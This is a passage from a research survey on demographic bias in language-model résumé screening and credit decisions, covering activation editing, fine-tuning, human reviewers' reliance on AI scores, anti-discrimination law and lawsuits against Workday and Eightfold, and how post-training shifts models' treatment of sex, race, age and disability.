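| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | About 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | About 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | About 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The details also affected the results. Chinese men ranked highest most often, while Malay and Indian women tended to rank near the bottom. This differs from the American pattern, in which recent models more often favour women and Black applicants, so an employer can't assume that a tool will favour the same groups in another country. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, and ordinary résumés would usually give weaker clues.

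If a language model wrote the résumé, the wording can reveal gender even after the name is removed. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had models write German résumés from 30 real applicant profiles, each under 40 names. They then deleted the names, replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones, and trained a simple classifier to guess the gender of the original name from the remaining words. It was right 82.5% of the time for résumés written by GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% for random guessing. It could hardly tell whether the original name was German or Turkish.

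The strongest clue to an applicant's sex was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use the gendered equivalent, and the software's neutral replacement for that word still revealed the difference. Leininger and colleagues stress that a recoverable clue does not prove discrimination, since a screening model might never use it. Applicants can avoid this clue by leaving their name out of the prompt when they ask a model to write their résumé.

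An employer can delete names from applications without losing anything it needs, but deleting everything that hints at race or sex would also remove useful information. For example, Spanish is useful in some customer service jobs, and membership in a robotics club can be evidence of technical interest. The employer could instead use software to extract only the details that the job requires, though this might miss unusual but relevant experience. Losing information can be more serious in medical triage, because age and sex can affect a patient's medical risk.

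### Editing the model's internal activity

A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, known as an activation. Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, which changes the part of each activation that carries information about race or sex. The calculation has four steps, repeated for each layer:

1. Run the model on short descriptions of people that differ in race, and average the activations for each group. Call the two averages r₊ and r₋.
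2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, u, that separates the two groups.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½ × (r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. Whenever the model reads a file, move each activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The dot stands for the sum of entry-by-entry products, as in the cosine formula, and gives an activation's position along the direction u. Suppose the averages for white and Black applicants lie at 8 and 2, so the midpoint is 5. The correction moves an activation at 7.5 back by 2.5 and one at 3 forward by 2, so both end up at 5. The parts of each activation at right angles to u stay the same. The researchers calculated a second direction for sex and applied both corrections at every token.

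The table shows the gaps with Meta's description, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. Positive gaps favour Black or female applicants. The last column shows the change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Race gap, before → after (points) | Gender gap, before → after (points) | Change on general test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 0.3 → −0.5 | −0.5 |
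| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 0.7 | −3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 6.8 → 2.4 | −0.1 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on the college test, although they had calculated the directions from short artificial descriptions that did not use colleges as clues.

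Those limits apply to averages over four instructions, but an employer would use only one. Under one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points, and under another it favoured men by 3.2. Each figure comes from only about a hundred résumés, so some of the variation may be noise.

Editing can also change how many people pass. Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0% after editing. The rate rose from 48% to 67% for white applicants and from 59% to 67% for Black applicants, whom the model had already favoured. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain why the rate also rose for the favoured group. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general. The general test doesn't show whether the edited models were still good at picking the better candidate, which matters more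 to an employer.

### Whether the edit carries over

An edit to a model's activations that is calculated from one kind of prompt may fail on another. Nguyen and Tan looked for the part of Gemma 2B's activations that carried race in a university admissions task, and replaced it with the average over all races. This cut the model's bias score by 57%, and repeating the search for hiring cut it by 38%. The edit from the admissions task also worked on hiring decisions. But when they presented the admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of sentences, the edit made the model reject nearly everyone. When the prompt stated race outright, the edit did no better than replacing the entire activation with an average. On a second small model, Llama 3.2 3B, the method reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

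Karvonen and Marks got better transfer, perhaps because they used larger models and edited every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token. Neither study varied these choices separately, so the reason is uncertain.

An edit can also change a model's answers without removing the information it targeted. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B, using classifiers trained to read gender from the model's activations. The classifiers recovered the original gender 78% of the time from the unedited model and 89% to 99% of the time after standard methods had pushed it towards the other gender. A more complex method reduced this to 63%, but also made the classifiers 6.7 points less accurate at reading the person's profession. These results do not refute Karvonen and Marks, who moved the model to a midpoint rather than towards the other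 gender, but they suggest that a small gap on one test is weak evidence that an edit has removed information about gender.

Arcuschin and colleagues reproduced the original bias but did not test the edit, so the evidence for it still comes mainly from four open models from 2024 and 2025. An edit also corrects only for characteristics that someone has calculated a direction for. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that models penalise disabled candidates, and corrections for race and sex would probably not remove that penalty.

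### Training the model for the task

Fine-tuning trains a model further, which changes its weights. An employer could show the model each résumé under many names, always with the same correct score, until the name no longer affected the model's score. The employer would need scores it trusted, because a model trained on biased decisions will learn the bias. To study this, an experiment in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) mixes known amounts of gender bias into hiring preferences and then trains models on them.

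The evidence that fine-tuning can remove bias from scores is thin. Anzenberg and colleagues compared Match Score with general models and concluded that a hiring model can be both fairer and more accurate, but Match Score is their employer's product. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training a general model against bias.

Other experiments fine-tuned models for related tasks. In *Foundation Models at Work*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite job advertisements so that a recommendation system would match them with more diverse candidates. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe people in various occupations as both assertive and caring. The model learned to do this from finished examples but not from pairs of better and worse answers. The training method may therefore matter as much as the decision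 to train, but writing a balanced sentence is a very different task from scoring an applicant fairly.

### Choosing a method and checking that it works

| Method | What it needs | What it can fix | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Control of the prompt | Part of the gap, depending on the model and wording | Gaps under the full working prompt, or a jump in acceptances or rejections |
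| Redaction | Software that finds identifying details | The whole effect of whatever it deletes | Gaps linked to colleges, languages or hobbies, or more refusals |
| Internal editing | Model weights and examples from each group | Effects of identity that the model infers from several kinds of clue | Gaps under a new prompt format, or worse choices between candidates |
| Fine-tuning | Weights or a training service, and trustworthy scores | Possibly any bias the examples cover | Gaps for jobs or signs of identity missing from the examples |

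Removing names is the best place to start, because it is easy and certain to eliminate bias caused by the names themselves. But an audit that swaps names can then no longer detect bias, so the employer has to test for it by varying the remaining clues to race and sex.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes how to build such a test. A language model first writes résumés with no signs of identity, then makes versions of each that add one sign, such as a disability or a long commute, without changing the skills or experience. A separate check compares how qualified the versions appear, because the model can accidentally weaken a résumé when it adds a sign of identity. The employer should repeat the test whenever its company description or cut-off changes, and include some pairs in which one candidate is clearly better.

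## Human reviewers and legal duties

Employers that use AI to screen applicants often say that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. How well that review protects an applicant like Elena Marsh depends on whether the reviewer sees her file and how strongly the score influences the reviewer.

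### Reviewers who follow a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues tested the score's influence on 528 people in the United States, whom they recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, then picked three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). These four had similar qualifications, while the fifth had worked in a different occupation. Names and membership in student or heritage associations signalled race.

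Each participant chose once without AI, then three times with simulated AI recommendations. A neutral system recommended one white candidate and one from the other group. A severely biased system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased system matched the average racial bias of three real embedding models, or reversed it.

Any participant who picked three of the four similar candidates had to pick both men from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant picked both white men.

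| AI recommendations | Jobs paying $110,000–135,000 | Jobs paying $30,000–35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white men | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white men | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no clear racial preference of their own, but followed the system's bias, whichever race it favored. When the system was moderately biased, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the system's.

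The 90% figure describes participants' choices, not candidates' chances of selection. Without AI, each group had about a 75% chance of selection for the better-paid jobs. When the system was severely biased towards white men, their chance rose to about 95% and the other groups' fell to about 55%. This 40-percentage-point gap would probably have been wider if participants had not had to pick a third person in addition to the two the system recommended.

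The experiment made it easy to follow the system. The four main candidates were about equally good, so accepting a recommendation never meant choosing a worse candidate. The results show that reviewers carry a system's bias into their decisions when candidates are about equal, but not that they would reject a clearly stronger candidate. The participants were also less careful than a good recruiter would be. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original 2,300 trials. Wilson and colleagues excluded these trials, and others because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526.

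Distrusting the system did little to protect participants from its bias. Among those who called its recommendations poor, severe bias against white men for the better-paid jobs still cut the chance of choosing both white men by about 45 percentage points. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), published by the researchers' university, the University of Washington, concludes that even if people can recognise AI bias, their awareness isn't strong enough to cancel it. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13%, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

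An AI tool's influence on human reviewers can also reduce discrimination. *From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026) describes a study of human-resources professionals in which AI designed for inclusion reduced discrimination against disabled candidates.

### Recruiters on a real platform

Professional recruiters with more time can improve on an algorithm's list. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an algorithm suggested 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The algorithm was a text model trained for this purpose rather than a general chatbot. It read a job advertisement and a CV together and predicted how well they matched. Recruiters could check its list before doing their own search, or skip it. The search results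 hid names, photos and gender.

The researchers divided the selection rate for women's CVs by the rate for men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. To compare the algorithm with recruiters, they took the same number of its top suggestions as the number of people the recruiter had contacted.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped its list | 0.813 |
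| Recruiters who checked its list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – contacts from the list | 0.791 |
| – contacts from their own later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters made the algorithm's list of candidates more balanced, and balanced it further with their own searches. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to closer scrutiny, because the candidates recruiters contacted were a more balanced group than those whose CVs they only viewed.

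The paper also concludes that recruiters and the algorithm together did better than recruiters alone. That is less certain, because recruiters decided when to use the algorithm's list. The algorithm's own ratio was 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, which implies roughly 0.68 for the others. The vacancies where they checked it were therefore already easier to balance, which could account for much of the difference between 0.813 and 0.854.

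The study shows that recruiters can correct part of an algorithm's imbalance when they can search beyond its list, which participants in the American experiment could not do. It doesn't show who was hired. A ratio below 1 doesn't prove discrimination, because the calculation counted every available CV, whether or not the person suited the job.

Reviewers may work less hard when the tool is better. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention when they used a good one. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors as a system improves.

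### Applicants whom no reviewer sees

A reviewer who receives only a shortlist can remove people from it but can't restore anyone the system rejected. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and a tool advances 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified. The recruiter receives 170 files, 80 from qualified applicants and 90 from unqualified ones. Even a perfect recruiter can only remove the 90, because the other 20 qualified applicants are among the 830 files that nobody opens. A random check of 100 rejected files would find two or three of them. Few applicants would be recovered this way, but regular checks would let the employer estimate how many qualified applicants it was losing.

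Records from the hiring company pymetrics suggest that applicants were often rejected without anyone reading their applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat the company's "do not recommend" label as a rejection, because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average and staff could not have read them all. They cite research on smaller pools in which employers shortlisted 18% to 31% of the applicants an algorithm ranked in the bottom half.

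The problem is worse when many employers use the same vendor. Among people who applied to four positions through the vendor pymetrics, 10% received no recommendation. If four employers each independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate at pymetrics, about 3% would be rejected by all four. The company reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications.

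Bommasani and colleagues found no such clustering in the data from Kline and colleagues' field experiment. But Kline and colleagues made their invented applicants similarly appealing. Real applicants vary in quality, and weak ones would fail in several places even if the screeners were unrelated, so some of the clustering may be legitimate. In a simulation with 939 real applicants, 52 of 495 pymetrics models recommended even the least successful applicant, so every applicant was suitable for something.

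A system can avoid rejecting people whose files no one has read by setting only the order in which reviewers read them. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) describes such a tool for academic hiring, where a committee reads every CV but starts with the most promising. The tool learns from CVs that the committee has already judged. A common training method, uncertainty sampling, asks people to judge the cases the model is least certain about. Here it increased the total work, because the committee spent time on CVs it would otherwise have skipped. If committees skip CVs near the bottom of the pile, the reading order can become a cut-off that no one chose.

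### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a disparate-impact case has up to three steps:

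1. The applicant shows that a particular practice, such as a cut-off score, causes a disparity.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative with less impact.

Under the second step, an employer whose model produces an impact ratio of 0.7 has a legal as well as a practical need for evidence that the scores identify people who can do the job, and few vendors publish such evidence.

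Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs based on race or sex, so an employer cannot lawfully fix a disparity by lowering one group's cut-off until its selection rate matches another's. It is less clear how the rule applies when an employer edits a model's internal representation of race, which changes scores without setting a separate standard for any group.

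Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has weakened. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told agencies to give it low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. Neither step repealed the law, so applicants can still sue. Bommasani and colleagues think the effect on future policy is unclear.

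### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before use. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

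For tools that produce scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Few employers would use the median as their cut-off, and a higher cut-off can produce a lower ratio between groups. Suppose two equally large groups average 72 and 70, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Then 54% and 46% of them score above the median of 71, a ratio of 0.85. At a cut-off of 85, the shares are 9.7% and 6.7%, a ratio of 0.69. An employer using that cut-off would fall below four-fifths, even though its published audit reported a ratio above it.

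Pooling data also hides disparities. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers and doesn't address the difference between pooled and position-level ratios. The required audits also don't cover age or disability.

The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. Under the city's rules, a score falls outside that definition if it is one factor among several and carries no more weight than the others. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their use of a score is exempt, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research on the resulting "null compliance". When a company publishes no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it uses no such tool, considers itself exempt or is breaking the law.

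In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Relying on complaints is unlikely to work, because applicants often don't know that a tool scored them.

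### European limits on automated decisions

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

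In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself a decision based "solely" on automated processing if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. Had the court accepted this argument, neither company would have owed her an adequate explanation, since the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

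The reasoning could extend to a hiring vendor whose scores recruiters almost always follow. Under this reasoning, how reviewers use the scores matters more than their job titles.

In a February 2025 case about the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data produced the result, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. The court suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the outcome. Changing an applicant's data and comparing the outcomes is also the way to test a language model's stated reasons for refusing a loan.

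### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems before they harm anyone. It classes systems as high-risk if they evaluate job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or triage emergency patients. Providers of these systems must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical documentation and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

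Under the Act, anyone who changes a general system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk counts as its provider. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a résumé screener may therefore take on the provider's duties as well.

Most of these duties were to take effect on August 2, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as many medical devices.

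The Act requires designers to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output. However, the Act sets no minimum number of errors they must catch, and the American experiment suggests that awareness and the power to override may not be enough.

### State rules and what applicants want

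California has two sets of rules. The first, civil rights regulations in effect since October 2025, explicitly applies the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and requires employers to keep related records for four years. Evidence that an employer tested for bias, or didn't, can count in a lawsuit.

California's privacy regulations give businesses until January 1, 2027 to comply with duties on automated decisions about matters such as hiring. Businesses must give notice before using a system, provide information about how it works and, in some cases, offer a way to opt out. The duties don't apply if a person who can interpret the output also reviews other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This definition of human involvement is more exact than those in most laws, but an employer could meet it with a reviewer who rarely disagrees with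 the system.

Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed its start to June 30, 2026. In 2026 legislators moved to replace it with a narrower law that centres on notices, explanations and human review and would take effect in January 2027.

Job seekers seem to value a human decision and a right of appeal more than audits. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), respondents chose between imaginary hiring processes. They were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a person decided after seeing AI suggestions than if AI decided alone. A right of appeal added 15.6 points, an opt-out 12.9 and a bias audit 6.8. Respondents valued these procedural features about as much when the AI made more errors, so they apparently want them for more than accuracy. But people who prefer human decisions may assume that reviewers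 are more independent of the AI than they really are.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations require lenders to give reasons for rejecting an application, a duty most employers don't have. The lender must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

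The legal duty to give reasons for a decision is hard to satisfy with a language model's own explanation. The mortgage tests by Agarwal and colleagues showed that a model may cite facts that aren't in the file. Even a plausible reason doesn't meet the legal standard if it played no part in the decision.

If the lender relied on a report from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to identify the bureau and tell the applicant about the right to obtain the report and dispute errors. The act also covers reports that employers buy about job applicants. Before rejecting someone because of such a report, the employer must give them a copy and a description of their rights.

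### The cases against Workday and Eightfold

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, as WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports. *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a vendor can be liable, rather than just the employers that use its software. In 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim.

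In June 2026 the court also refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The claims include disability discrimination (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, calls the ruling a warning to human-resources leaders. But at this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would be unlawful if true, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminated.

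More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. The company says it is a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and argues there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. The class hearing is set for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

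The dispute concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them using different data, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them. If that is right, one set of statistics may not describe every applicant's experience. Analyzing each position separately would be more accurate, but if the disparities differed between jobs, the claims could be harder to try together.

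Mobley sued about three months after ChatGPT's release, so general-purpose chatbots can't explain the years of rejections behind his complaint. A ruling on vendor liability could still affect companies that sell résumé screeners built on language models.

Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, the company behind the Match Score model, in California in January 2026. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants and rates their likely success from 0 to 5, which would make its ratings consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Applicants would then be entitled to see the reports and dispute errors. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses information that applicants and employers provide. The claim depends on whether Eightfold assembles or evaluates information about people for employers, not on proof of discrimination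 or on whether a language model calculates the rating.

### What the rules ask for and what audits can measure

| Rule | What has to be shown | What a test can measure | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Different treatment because of identity | Whether changing only the name changes the decision | The employer's intent, and the effect of clues other than names |
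| Disparate impact | A disparity from a particular practice, and whether the job justifies it | Selection rates for each position | Whether rejected applicants would have done well |
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratios by sex and race | Those ratios, often from pooled data | Age, disability and the cut-off actually used |
| EU AI Act | Appropriate accuracy, risk management and effective oversight | Accuracy, repeatability and gaps between groups | How good is good enough |
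| EU limits on automated decisions | Whether the decision really rests on the score | How often reviewers depart from the score | Whether agreement reflects independent judgement |
| Credit notices | The main reasons for a refusal | Whether changing a fact in the file changes the answer | How to rank reasons that matter only in combination |

A name-swapping audit and a comparison of selection rates can give opposite answers about one tool, because they address different legal questions.

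Override rates are the hardest of these measurements to interpret. A recruiter who agrees with the system 95% of the time may be approving its choices without reading the files, or the system may be good. An employer can distinguish the two by hiding the score on a random sample of files and comparing recruiters' decisions on those files with the ones they make when they can see the score. If recruiters who can't see the scores would advance many of the applicants rejected by those who can, the score is driving the decisions. The sample has to include files below the cut-off, or it will miss applicants the system rejected before a recruiter saw their files.

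## Whether general alignment training should shape how models score people

An employer chooses the prompt and cut-off, but the developer has already trained certain tendencies into the model. Whether those tendencies should extend to judging people depends partly on how they affect scores now.

### What comparisons across model years can show

In name-based audits, most recent models that favour any group favour women and Black applicants, though in the largest audit GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white and male names. A common explanation is that models absorb old prejudices from their original training text and alignment training then overcorrects for them. Gao and colleagues propose this for their 14 models, and Knowledge at Wharton raises it for the study of Texas teaching applications. Hoffstedde and colleagues also suspect alignment training, but say their design can't establish the cause.

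Comparing old models with new ones gives weak evidence about the effect of alignment training. GPT-3.5-turbo had alignment training too, so it can't stand in for a model without any. Training text, size and provider also changed between generations. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) finds many more women among the characters GPT-4o invents than among those GPT-2 XL invents, and suggests alignment training as a reason. The same problem is more pronounced in this comparison, because GPT-2 XL came out in 2019, is far smaller, and learned from different text.

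The consistency of the pattern is better evidence of a systematic effect. When Arcuschin and colleagues extended their search for unstated biases from hiring to loans and university admissions, all 22 gender findings favoured women and all 21 racial or ethnic findings favoured minorities. Many of these 43 findings are overlapping versions of one test, so they are not all independent. Companies also train their models on much of the same public text, which could produce a shared pattern without alignment training.

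### The same model before and after

Some developers publish both a base model and the finished model trained from it. The two share the same pretraining data, size and developer, but comparing them shows only the combined effect of all later training, from following instructions to fairness norms.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten such pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants across 177 occupations, and every résumé stated the applicant's sex, race and disability status outright. The researchers then estimated how much each fact counted:

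ln(P(first chosen) ÷ P(second chosen)) = β × (difference in identity) + Σ weight × (difference in qualification)

If β is zero, identity makes no difference. If it is 0.10, an even contest becomes 52.5% to 47.5%.

Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black applicants by 413%, and the penalty for disabled applicants by 152%. It also increased the weight on every qualification, by 235% to 352%. The base models had been choosing almost at random, so the large percentages are weaker evidence of overcorrection than they seem. The table converts the estimates into more familiar units.

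| Comparison | Chance of beating an equally qualified rival, base → finished | Equivalent in years of education, base → finished |
|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 50.6% → 53.2% | +1.2 → +1.3 |
| Black against white applicant | 50.5% → 52.4% | +0.9 → +1.0 |
| Disabled against non-disabled applicant | 49.1% → 47.8% | −1.6 → −0.9 |

The middle column is the relevant one for an applicant in a close contest, and it shows that identity came to matter more. The last column shows how much identity counted relative to education, which hardly changed for sex and race. Relative to each of the five qualifications, the advantage for women grew by 10% to 48%, depending on the qualification, and the disability penalty shrank. The base models' figures are rough because all their weights were small, but most of the "amplification" seems to come from models becoming less random.

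The base models also slightly favoured women and Black applicants, which doesn't fit the idea that alignment training reversed a prejudice in their training text. Recent base models may have learned some of this preference from text that earlier chatbots wrote.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) used weaker signals of identity, closer to those in a real résumé. Names indicated race and sex, and graduation years indicated whether an applicant was under 35 or over 45. The study tested ten pairs of models from ten providers, and each version chose between two applicants 121,600 times.

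On average, post-training raised the selection rate by 1.5 percentage points for Black applicants and 1.1 points for women. Nearly all of the racial shift came from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions had chosen applicants with Black names about 7 points less often. After post-training, the gaps were −0.2 and +1.0 points, so the shift in these models removed an existing penalty and was not an overcorrection. Without those two models, the average racial shift was close to zero. The shift for women fell to 0.5 points without one outlier, Nemotron Nano 3.

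The effect was clearer for age. Post-training lowered the selection rate for older applicants by 3.6 points on average, and the rate fell in eight of the ten models. The result was similar when the models rated applicants individually. But here too, post-training also strengthened other preferences. Averaged over the ten models, the weight on matching skills grew about 2.3-fold, and the penalty for older applicants grew about 2.7-fold.

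AllenAI publishes intermediate versions of its Olmo model, so Bone and colleagues could see when the change happened. The penalty for older applicants rose from 5.1 points to 10.1 during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, and was still 9.3 points after two further stages. Supervised fine-tuning also brought the largest improvement in the model's attention to qualifications. Over the whole process, a 2-point preference for Black names disappeared, while a preference of about 2.5 points for women barely changed.

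Post-training does change how models judge people, but mostly by strengthening preferences that the base model already had. The evidence that it adds a tilt towards women and Black applicants is strongest when the applicant's file explicitly states their gender or race. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found a related difference in what models write about people in various occupations. When gender was stated, supervised fine-tuning made the text about women more positive relative to the text about men, by 0.47 standard deviations. When gender was only assumed, fine-tuning made the text about women less positive relative to the text about men, by 0.28 standard deviations. Models may be learning how to respond when identity is mentioned rather than learning to judge people equally.

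The wording of a job advertisement can affect how models score candidates of different races. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), most models gave non-white candidates higher scores when the advertisement used inclusive language, by as much as 2.03 points for Gemma 3. When the advertisement used coded exclusionary language, Mistral scored non-white candidates 1.27 points lower than white candidates. The researchers call the first pattern "prosocial overcorrection" but note that scholars disagree about whether it is a bias or a remedy.

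### Why disability goes the other way

Olmo's training data is public, so Wang and colleagues searched it to find out why disabled applicants fare worse while women and Black applicants fare better. Of the 110,295 safety examples they examined in the fine-tuning data, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.1% mentioned race and 5.8% mentioned gender. Examples arguing for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race.

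They also measured how much a label such as "disabled" affected the model's tendency to choose a candidate. In Olmo's final layer, post-training shifted this effect upward for race and gender and slightly downward for disability. The explanation is plausible, but the safety examples make up only about 5% of the fine-tuning data, and nobody has trained a second Olmo on balanced examples to see whether the penalty disappears.

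### How a reward model can teach different treatment

Many developers also train with a reward model, a separate model that scores answers and stands in for human judges. It learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. The usual formula treats the chance that people prefer answer y to answer y′ for prompt x as:

P(y preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Here r is the reward. Only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt matters, so the reward model need not use the same scale for a prompt about a woman and a prompt about a man.

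In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a public reward model by keeping an answer fixed and changing the person in the prompt. The model scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white person or a man. This flat bonus does no harm by itself under GRPO, a common training method that compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

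The harm comes when the reward model scores different kinds of answer higher for different people. Suppose it gives a warm answer 6 and a direct one 4 for a woman, but 5 and 7 for a man. After subtracting each prompt's average, the warm answer scores +1 for the woman and −1 for the man, and the direct answer scores −1 for the woman and +1 for the man. Training then pushes the model to be warm with women and direct with men.

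Demir and colleagues ran this kind of training on a small model, Qwen3-4B. They first trained it to answer questions using 10,000 examples that mentioned no people. After this, race and sex barely affected its yes-or-no decisions, but its answers were not very helpful. Over 1,000 steps of ordinary reward training, its answers improved, but its decisions came to depend more on race and sex. It also became worse at identifying when two groups should get equal treatment.

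This is the most direct evidence that ordinary training for helpfulness can create unequal treatment, because the researchers controlled the starting point and changed only the training. They used one small model, one reward model and an unusually neutral starting point, so the effect in a commercial model could be smaller or larger.

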